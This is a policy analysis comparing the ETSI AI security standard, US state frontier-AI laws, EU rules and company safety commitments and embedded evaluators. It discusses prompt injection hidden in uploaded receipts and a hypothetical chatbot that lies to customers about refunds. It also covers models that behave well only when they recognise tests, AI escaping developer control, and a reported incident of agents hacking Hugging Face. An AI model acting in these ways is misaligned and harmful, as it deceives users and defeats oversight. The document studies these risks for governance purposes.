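A tester can check with one login attempt whether a camera accepts the password "admin". A chatbot is harder to test because the same attack may fail many times and then succeed. Suppose a laboratory uploads 200 receipts with hidden instructions and the chatbot ignores them all. By a common statistical rule, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1.5 percent (3 divided by 200). At that rate, a fraudster who uploaded 1,000 such receipts would succeed about 15 times. The calculation also assumes that the fraudster's tricks resemble the laboratory's, but a fraudster may look for ones that don't. ETSI's standard sets no acceptable failure rate, so two laboratories could reach different verdicts from identical results.

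Other requirements are easier to assess. Around 30 of the 49 ask mainly for training, documents, plans, notices or internal procedures. An assessor can confirm that the shop has an inventory of its AI assets, a plan for incidents and a published vulnerability disclosure policy, though judging whether the plan is any good takes more skill. (ETSI requires device makers to include reply times in their disclosure policies, but the AI standard asks only that a policy be "clear and accessible".)

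*Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post by Hall for the British government, describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements". That description fits the documentation requirements but is too generous for the requirement to withstand attacks. The AI standard mostly covers what a company must do, so it resembles a risk-management standard more than it resembles the device baseline, which mostly covers what a product such as a camera must do. A shop could have every document in order and still run a chatbot that follows an instruction hidden in a receipt.

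ETSI's guide won't settle these disputes, because it doesn't explain how to verify conformity. A separate specification, TS 104 216, is meant to cover that, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. The device standard also came out before its test specification. ETSI was preparing a report that applies the principles to generative AI, and ETSI (2026) expected the report to be more prescriptive where necessary. If the report includes specific attacks and pass marks, it could make laboratory verdicts much more consistent.

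An assessment of a chatbot can also go out of date quickly. The frontier developer may replace the model while the shop's software stays the same, and the new model may follow instructions that the old one did not. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. The security standard requires the shop to tell users before it updates a model, but ETSI only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Anyone who certifies chatbots should therefore name the model version on the certificate and withdraw the certificate when the model changes.

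### What the standard leaves out

The standard doesn't limit an AI system's capabilities, and it has little on how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. ETSI excludes misuse from the scope of its guide, although it expects some security measures, such as limits on how many requests a user can make, to make misuse harder. Suppose a customer asks the frontier developer's model for help with a biological weapon and gets it without having to trick the model. The developer could still meet all 49 requirements if it had secured the model and kept the right records.

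The standard also sets no limits on misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues aims its makers didn't intend. If the shop trains its chatbot to close as many complaints as possible, for example, the chatbot might learn to tell customers falsely that their refunds are on the way. A threat analysis could easily miss this because no attacker is involved. The most relevant principles are those on human responsibility and monitoring, which together have only two requirements and seven recommendations. One of the requirements applies only if the company has chosen human oversight to control a risk.

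Good security does help with safety, however, because someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards. ETSI requires "proportionate protections" for confidential model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It doesn't specify what would be proportionate for a model that could help make weapons. ETSI lists an early version of OpenAI's safety framework among the references for its design principle, but doesn't require developers to have such a framework.

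The narrow scope was probably the right choice. In DSIT's consultation, support for each principle ranged from 83 to 90 percent, and the national bodies approved the standard in three months. They would hardly have agreed so quickly on which capabilities are too dangerous to release. But a company could advertise that its chatbot meets "the European baseline for AI", and many customers would wrongly assume that someone had checked the chatbot's accuracy.

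### Early signs of uptake

National standards bodies adopted the standard quickly. It took effect in Estonia on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published it a week later, according to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). These adoptions are weak evidence of demand, because national bodies had to publish or endorse the standard by 30 September 2026.

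ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a May article promoting the standard, reports that ETSI has mapped the requirements to American and Singaporean guidance on AI security. The mapping helps companies that already follow that guidance, but it doesn't mean that either government has endorsed the standard. The article names no company that has declared conformity, no certificate and no government that requires the standard. ETSI would presumably have mentioned a prominent adopter if it had one. But the standard was only five months old, and a certificate would mean little without an agreed way to test conformity.

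The British government was slow to promote the standard it had started. DSIT had promised to update its code to match ETSI's text, but in May 2026 the web page for its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) still showed no update since January 2025. The delay makes little practical difference because the texts are so similar, but the page still described the standard as a future one when it already existed.

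Purchasing contracts are a more promising route. Hall suggests that organisations cite the standard in procurement and in their requirements for suppliers. In the standard itself, ETSI requires developers and operators to investigate outside providers before working with them, and recommends making sure that those providers follow the standard too. A large bank that adopted the standard might therefore ask its chatbot suppliers to follow it. A furniture shop has much less influence over a frontier developer, and may have to accept whatever assurances the developer publishes.

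None of this evidence shows how many companies meet the requirements. Researchers could start to find out with little effort by checking AI companies' websites for vulnerability disclosure policies, as Copper Horse does for device makers. A company without such a policy fails the standard, even if it has endorsed it.

### A global standard without an EU law

TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* quotes ETSI's description of its text as the "first globally applicable European Standard (EN) for AI cybersecurity". The claim is true in the sense that a company anywhere can download the standard for free and follow it. The British code behind it also built on earlier guidelines that 19 international partners had endorsed. But only European national bodies took part in the formal vote, and governments elsewhere have no duty to use the standard.

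Even within the EU, the standard has no legal role. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. The European Commission has requested harmonised standards to support the AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI. Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's AI security committee, told a workshop in May 2025 that ETSI "has not been invited to address" that request (*A view from ETSI TC SAI*, 2025). A company that follows ETSI's standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity with the Act.

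ETSI nevertheless advertises "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act", and ETSI (2025) has published a comparison of the Act with its own work. Such alignment could save a company some effort if the harmonised standards require similar records and tests. But the company would still have to show separately that it complies with the Act, so ETSI's promise of "lower compliance costs" depends on documents that other standards bodies are writing.

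The EU also requested new standards for its radio rules instead of using ETSI's device standard. ETSI's AI standard and the AI Act standards may end up more alike, since ETSI reports that experts from the CEN and CENELEC committee responsible for the AI Act standards contributed to its AI standard.

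## Where AI safety rules agree and differ

ETSI's AI standard deals mainly with attackers. Rules for frontier developers deal with what a model itself could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and no standards body has written a widely accepted baseline for that. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law instead. Members of the US Congress have put forward three proposals, and South Korea, Japan and China have rules of their own. The rules differ mainly in whom they cover, what companies must publish, how fast companies must report an incident, who checks compliance, and the penalties for violations.

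### Three states with almost the same law

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but reserves most duties for "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping substantially with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

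A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of its model weights. It must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

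New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and then amended it to resemble California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The New York State Senate's amending bill also defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

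| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | General-purpose models; safety duties above about 10^25 operations |
| What companies publish | Safety framework and a report on each model | Same | Same, plus the audit report | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to the regulator |
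| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Independent auditor every year | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

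Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Pozza, Scott and White regard New York's law as "another unique state standard", mainly because of its 72-hour deadline.

The first view seems closer to the truth, because differences of this kind add little work. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, so it can follow the strictest rule everywhere. Differing rules become a serious problem only when obeying one makes it harder to obey another, and the three state laws don't appear to conflict in that way.

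Audit requirements are the largest difference, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also finds. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law requires none. Illinois will require them from 2028. In the version that passed the state Senate, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

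The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, which makes these audits less demanding than they sound. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards". Suppose two developers find that their models help biology students, but not experts, with a dangerous procedure. One developer's framework forbids releasing a model that helps students, while the other's forbids release only if the model helps experts. If the first company withholds its model and the second releases an equally dangerous one, both will pass their audits.

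California's law has the same gap. It "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to a separate analysis for the California State Assembly. In May 2026 a New York senator introduced one bill to set minimum standards for safety frameworks and another to require third-party verification. The standards bill would do more for safety, because weak rules limit what an audit can achieve.

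The threshold of 10^26 operations could also become a problem, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build a leading model below it and escape the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $600 million. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, a funding source that many new laws lack. New York also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without an up-to-date filing, which an official can check in minutes.

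### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national law, and earlier in 2026 some members wanted to. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to set uniform national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

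By December that aim had mostly disappeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, and finds that none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ most on who does the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. MONITOR requires approval before any advanced model is released. Unlike FRONTIER, the SAFE AI Act includes binding federal safety standards, and it would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. Most of the Act's measures would start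 only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

A federal law could still spare developers some state paperwork. California and New York can accept a federal incident report in place of their own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. In Illinois, the Senate's version also requires the federal rule to mandate independent third-party audits. The SAFE AI Act might not qualify because its evaluators would work for the government, although an on-site government tester may well find more than an auditor who comes once a year.

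None of the three is close to becoming law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. The White House has instead relied on a voluntary accord in which six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

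### The EU's code of practice and its late standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers developers of general-purpose models, such as the model behind a chatbot. It also covers companies that build "high-risk" systems for particular uses, such as sorting job applications or controlling a safety function in a toy.

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

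These duties are nearly as general as the Cyber Resilience Act's "appropriate level of cybersecurity", so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for a framework much like California's and for outside evaluation of each developer's riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. But the full framework and the report on each model go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. A good system would let any researcher compare companies' promises, as California's does, and also give a regulator the much greater detail that the EU's provides.

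Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act. More than twenty had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer had signed. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to prove it meets them, as a camera maker must when it doesn't follow a harmonised standard.

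High-risk AI systems are supposed to have harmonised standards of their own. When the Act was still a proposal, the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* compared the Act's assessment procedure with ETSI's device tests. Under the proposal, makers of some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data could assess those systems themselves only if they applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, they needed an outside body. The final Act kept this rule, so an AI company can need an outside assessment because a standard is late, just as a door lock maker can.

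The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by the end of April 2025, but they missed the date. In October 2025 they adopted emergency procedures to finish by the end of 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, before the standards would have been ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states then settled on fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. The delay means companies don't have to guess how to comply, but it also leaves job applicants without the protection of these duties in the meantime.

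The European committee wrote a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, although the EU could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how a company should manage its AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes, and auditors can certify a company against it. But it lets the company set its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. This difference seems a better reason for a new text than the EU had for its radio rules.

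The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and has no official certification. Both documents play a small role in the state laws, which require a developer's safety framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer could probably meet that requirement with a paragraph mentioning NIST. The two documents have given companies a common vocabulary for risk, but neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

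### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models, defined by the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as in California, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the government. The government promised at least a year without fines, and the maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, is too small to put much financial pressure on a frontier developer.

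Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. Under the act, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy, and it can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and then advise the company. Japan took a similar approach to device labels. A company that cares about its reputation in Japan may well comply, but the law gives other companies little reason to.

China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must keep to "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing before launch. A 2024 technical document from China's standards committee sets pass marks. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable.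 The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.

No law in the United States or Europe has anything as exact as the Chinese test. But that test mostly covers political, discriminatory and unlawful content, which is easier to score than a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. A model could score 100 percent and still be dangerous by California's definition, or it could fail because it described a protest accurately.

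### One theft and five regulators

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU code and serves its model everywhere except China. At 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, it discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights. Nobody has been hurt. At 9 a.m. on 11 March, it learns that the intruders used the model to attack a hospital in Lyon and that a patient died as a result. The hospital restored its systems the next day.

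| Place | Report on the theft | Report on the death |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | By 9 a.m. on 14 March, to the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | None | By 9 a.m. on 14 March, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| California | None | By 26 March, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| European Union | By 6 March, to the AI Office | By 21 March, to the AI Office |
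| South Korea | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |
| Japan | None | None |

The first column shows a worrying gap in all three states' laws. The theft of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could lose its most dangerous model and have no duty under these laws to tell anyone until somebody was hurt. The EU code gives developers five days to report a theft. The states should copy this, because officials can do far more to prevent an attack if they learn of the theft beforehand.

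If the thieves were still attacking other hospitals on 11 March, the developer would also have to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. All three states have this rule in nearly the same words.

The death triggers reports to five authorities, counting Illinois's two separately. The American reports would be almost identical. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. California requires the same information. Yet none of the states accepts a report made to another, and there is no federal rule that could replace the state reports. Similarly, governments agreed on the requirements for device labels but still asked for separate proof. However, a developer can copy a one-page form in a few minutes, and it is harder to decide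 within 72 hours whether an event legally counts.

The states exempt these reports from their freedom of information laws, so the public will learn little from them. California will publish anonymous totals every year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because there are only a handful of developers, a total of two or three incidents will be hard to interpret, and zero could mean either that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them.

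### Laws for goods and models that never cross a border

Device law depends on a physical product. The British regulator can take enforcement action against a camera's importer, and a shop can refuse to stock the camera. An AI model that runs in a data centre in Oregon has no importer, and its developer can replace it overnight without shipping anything to Britain.

Trade law is similarly limited, because the World Trade Organization's rule favouring international standards applies to goods. A furniture shop that rents a model over the internet is buying a service, and the WTO's agreement on services imposes much weaker duties on technical standards, mostly in sectors a country has agreed to open. WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file, such as a set of model weights, is a good or a service. A country therefore runs less risk of a trade dispute by writing its own test for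 AI models than by writing its own password rule for connected devices.

EU product law covers only some AI services. The Cyber Resilience Act covers an assistant that a camera maker runs on its own server, if the camera needs the assistant to work. It probably doesn't cover the frontier developer's model behind that assistant, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a faulty system can claim compensation without proving negligence.

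The newer AI laws mostly avoid the problem of reaching developers based elsewhere. Under the AI Act, offering a model over the internet counts as placing it on the market, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. New York's law applies to models that operate even partly in the state. A regulator can't stop such a model at the border, but it can fine the company, and all the large developers have customers or offices in its jurisdiction that they would not want to lose.

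Models that a developer never sells are harder to regulate. A company might use its most capable model for months to write code and run experiments before releasing anything. Rules that apply when a product is placed on the market barely cover that period. The states' laws cover it by requiring regular summaries on internal use. In this respect the American laws, despite their small fines, fit AI better than European product law does.

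### One model for the world, or several

There are good reasons to expect these rules to converge. A security baseline for cameras had to reach hundreds of manufacturers, many of them obscure, while only a few companies train frontier models. Each company offers much the same model in most countries, and training a second one for Europe would be very expensive.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread, both because companies would apply them worldwide and because other governments would copy them. A company is more likely to apply a rule worldwide if making a separate version for the EU would mean splitting the product early in development. If a rule affects the training data, the company would need two training runs to make separate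 versions, so it will probably follow the rule everywhere. If a rule only requires telling users that they are talking to a machine, the company can show that notice in the EU and leave it out elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung's distinction still works well, although they wrote before the EU added its duties for general-purpose models. Tests for dangerous capabilities are run on the one model that everybody uses, so a developer that runs them for the AI Office has the results for California too. Filters on the model's answers are added late in development and are easy to vary. A developer can also keep a model out of a market altogether. In 2024 Meta decided not to release in the EU a model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

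The shared vocabulary of AI safety rules comes only partly from the EU. The American and South Korean threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in an order by President Biden in 2023. New York and Illinois copied their definitions from California rather than the EU. So far, any "California effect" is better documented than a "Brussels effect". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as "modeled in significant part" on those of California and New York.

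Rivalry between the United States and China is the most obvious reason to expect AI safety rules to diverge. The two governments want different things from these rules, and China's demands on political content conflict with what users elsewhere expect. The conflict affects American developers little, since they mostly don't offer their models in China. But because the rules differ, Chinese developers, whose models people download worldwide, may build to a standard that barely covers weapons or loss of control.

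The lack of a settled test is a more serious obstacle because it divides even governments that want the same thing. Device makers can all agree on whether two cameras share a password, but AI developers and regulators have not agreed on how much help with a pathogen is too much, or on how to measure it. Until they do, the laws will keep converging on the documents they require and the deadlines they set, while each company sets its own limits.

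Governments could recognise each other's AI safety rules before they agree on a common test, as some did with device labels. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as compliant with part of the bill if it had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Britain accepts Singapore's camera labels on similar reasoning, but those labels are backed by a list of 13 provisions that a laboratory has reviewed. A state that accepted the EU code would rely on the AI Office's judgement of a framework that the developer wrote itself.

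## What makes companies adopt a baseline

When a law lets each AI developer set its own safety limits, the law's effect depends largely on whether developers choose strict limits and keep to them. Most device makers did little about security until a law required it. AI companies have promised much more, and researchers have started to check whether they kept those promises.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

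In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The White House created no way of checking whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 76 percent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

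Even the average of 53 percent overstates companies' performance. Companies scored highest on the four indicators for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many passed only because they made no audio or image models. Without those indicators, the average falls to about 47 percent.

All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. They averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 met none of the three indicators. Those zeros don't prove neglect, because a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, which is harder to excuse because a reward has to be public to encourage people to report flaws.

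At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. According to the UK government, those that hadn't yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France. By February 2025, the government had added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, bringing the total to at least 18. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, at most two-thirds of the signatories.

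That is still better than the record of device makers, only about 40 percent of whom had a policy for flaw reports seven years after the British code called for one. But the comparison favors the AI companies, because the signatories had volunteered and most device makers had never promised anything.

The frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful benchmark is 54 percent, which a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The median company could therefore triple its score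 by copying its competitors.

The frameworks are often vaguest about the decisions that would cost companies the most. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so they can lower their standards when a competitor does without breaking their commitments. The study graded only the written frameworks, so the scores don't show how the companies behave.

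Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic's revised policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the change and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes expensive.

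State laws may encourage vague promises. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to replace "will pause" with "may consider pausing".

### Seven conditions and the device evidence

The device record allows a rough rating of seven conditions that might lead companies to adopt a baseline.

| Condition | Device evidence | Strength |
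|---|---|---|
| A duty tied to market access | The share of flaw-reporting policies with reply times rose from 39 to 60 percent in the year British law began to require them | Strong |
| Liability for sellers | Every maker sampled at three big British chains had a policy, compared with 9 of 15 at Amazon UK | Moderate |
| Large buyers that insist | 44 of 48 makers of business devices had a policy, although British law doesn't cover those devices | Moderate |
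| Requirements an outsider can check | Several American companies added a security contact after Consumer Reports published its results | Moderate |
| Low cost | A policy costs almost nothing, yet 76 percent of makers had none five years after the British code | Weak by itself |
| A visible disaster | The Mirai attacks led to new rules, but many makers ignored them | Strong for rules, weak for compliance |
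| Few producers | Seven of eight television makers had a policy, compared with 30 of 91 makers of home security products | Weak |

These conditions often occurred together, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, Britain imposed duties on makers and shops on the same day, and the television makers are both few and mostly famous brands.

### Regulators, sellers and buyers

Large frontier developers already face duties tied to market access in the European Union and some American states. They will probably publish and file the required documents, since the paperwork costs little and the markets are too valuable to leave. But device makers mostly did what British law specified and little more. A law that requires safety frameworks will therefore produce them, but the frameworks won't necessarily be strict.

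The closest AI equivalents of the shops that sell cameras are app stores and the cloud companies that rent out other developers' models. A law could stop them from offering a model whose developer has no published framework, much as British shops may not sell a camera without a statement of compliance. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, also develop models themselves, so they have much more at stake than a retailer such as Currys has in any one brand of camera.

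Large buyers could push AI companies to adopt a baseline, but mainly for risks to the buyers themselves. A bank that rents a model will probably insist on protection for its customers' data. It has far less reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, because nearly all of that harm would fall on others. Similarly, someone who uses an insecure camera to watch a bird table has little reason to pay for better security if a hijacked camera would mainly be used to attack other people.

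Governments are the buyers most likely to care about harm to third parties, but they need a finished standard to write into their contracts. The US government's plan to require the Cyber Trust Mark on the consumer devices it buys still lacks one.

### Checking a password and checking a model

Checking a device for a default password is easy compared with checking Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), this case rests on eight linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get the same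 result as one that always behaves well.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, whereas a camera's unique password remains in place when newer cameras are released.

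Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organisations.

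External evaluators have a good reason to work inside AI developers. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this argument because it now does this kind of work at OpenAI, but the argument is sound. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still training it, whereas a camera does its damage after the sale, so a laboratory can test one bought from a shop.

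The evaluators have no agreed list of provisions to test, so each investigates something different. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study by six people of whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Both questions are useful, but if Apollo finds few attempts at subversion at OpenAI while METR finds low risk at Anthropic, the two reports won't show which company is safer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

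Readers also can't fully check the evaluators' reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see.

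Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because some METR staff are friends with people at AI companies and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

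Critics are right that METR lacks authority, and only a law can fix that. The criticism that it is too friendly with Anthropic is weaker, because METR keeps publishing conclusions unfavorable to the company, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

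Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that companies can copy what works and outside scientists can help write the standards. This seems the right order. ETSI could write a rule about default passwords because the passwords and the ways attackers used them were already well known.

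Until that evidence exists, a baseline for frontier developers could at least require things an outsider can check. An official can easily find out whether a company has an outside evaluator, how many weeks the evaluator spent at the company, and how much of the evaluator's report the company redacted. These requirements would make companies' claims about oversight comparable, though they would not prove that a model is safe.

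### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Low cost alone did little to get device makers to adopt a baseline, but cost helps predict which promises AI companies keep. Delaying a model can cost far more than the staff time needed to publish a framework. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $1.7 billion a month. If a month's delay sent 5 percent of that to competitors, the developer would lose about $83 million, or 83 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

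Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, argues that this pressure leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly accepted commercial costs for safety, for example by putting strict filters on biological questions and delaying its Mythos model. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that something is possible and others follow.

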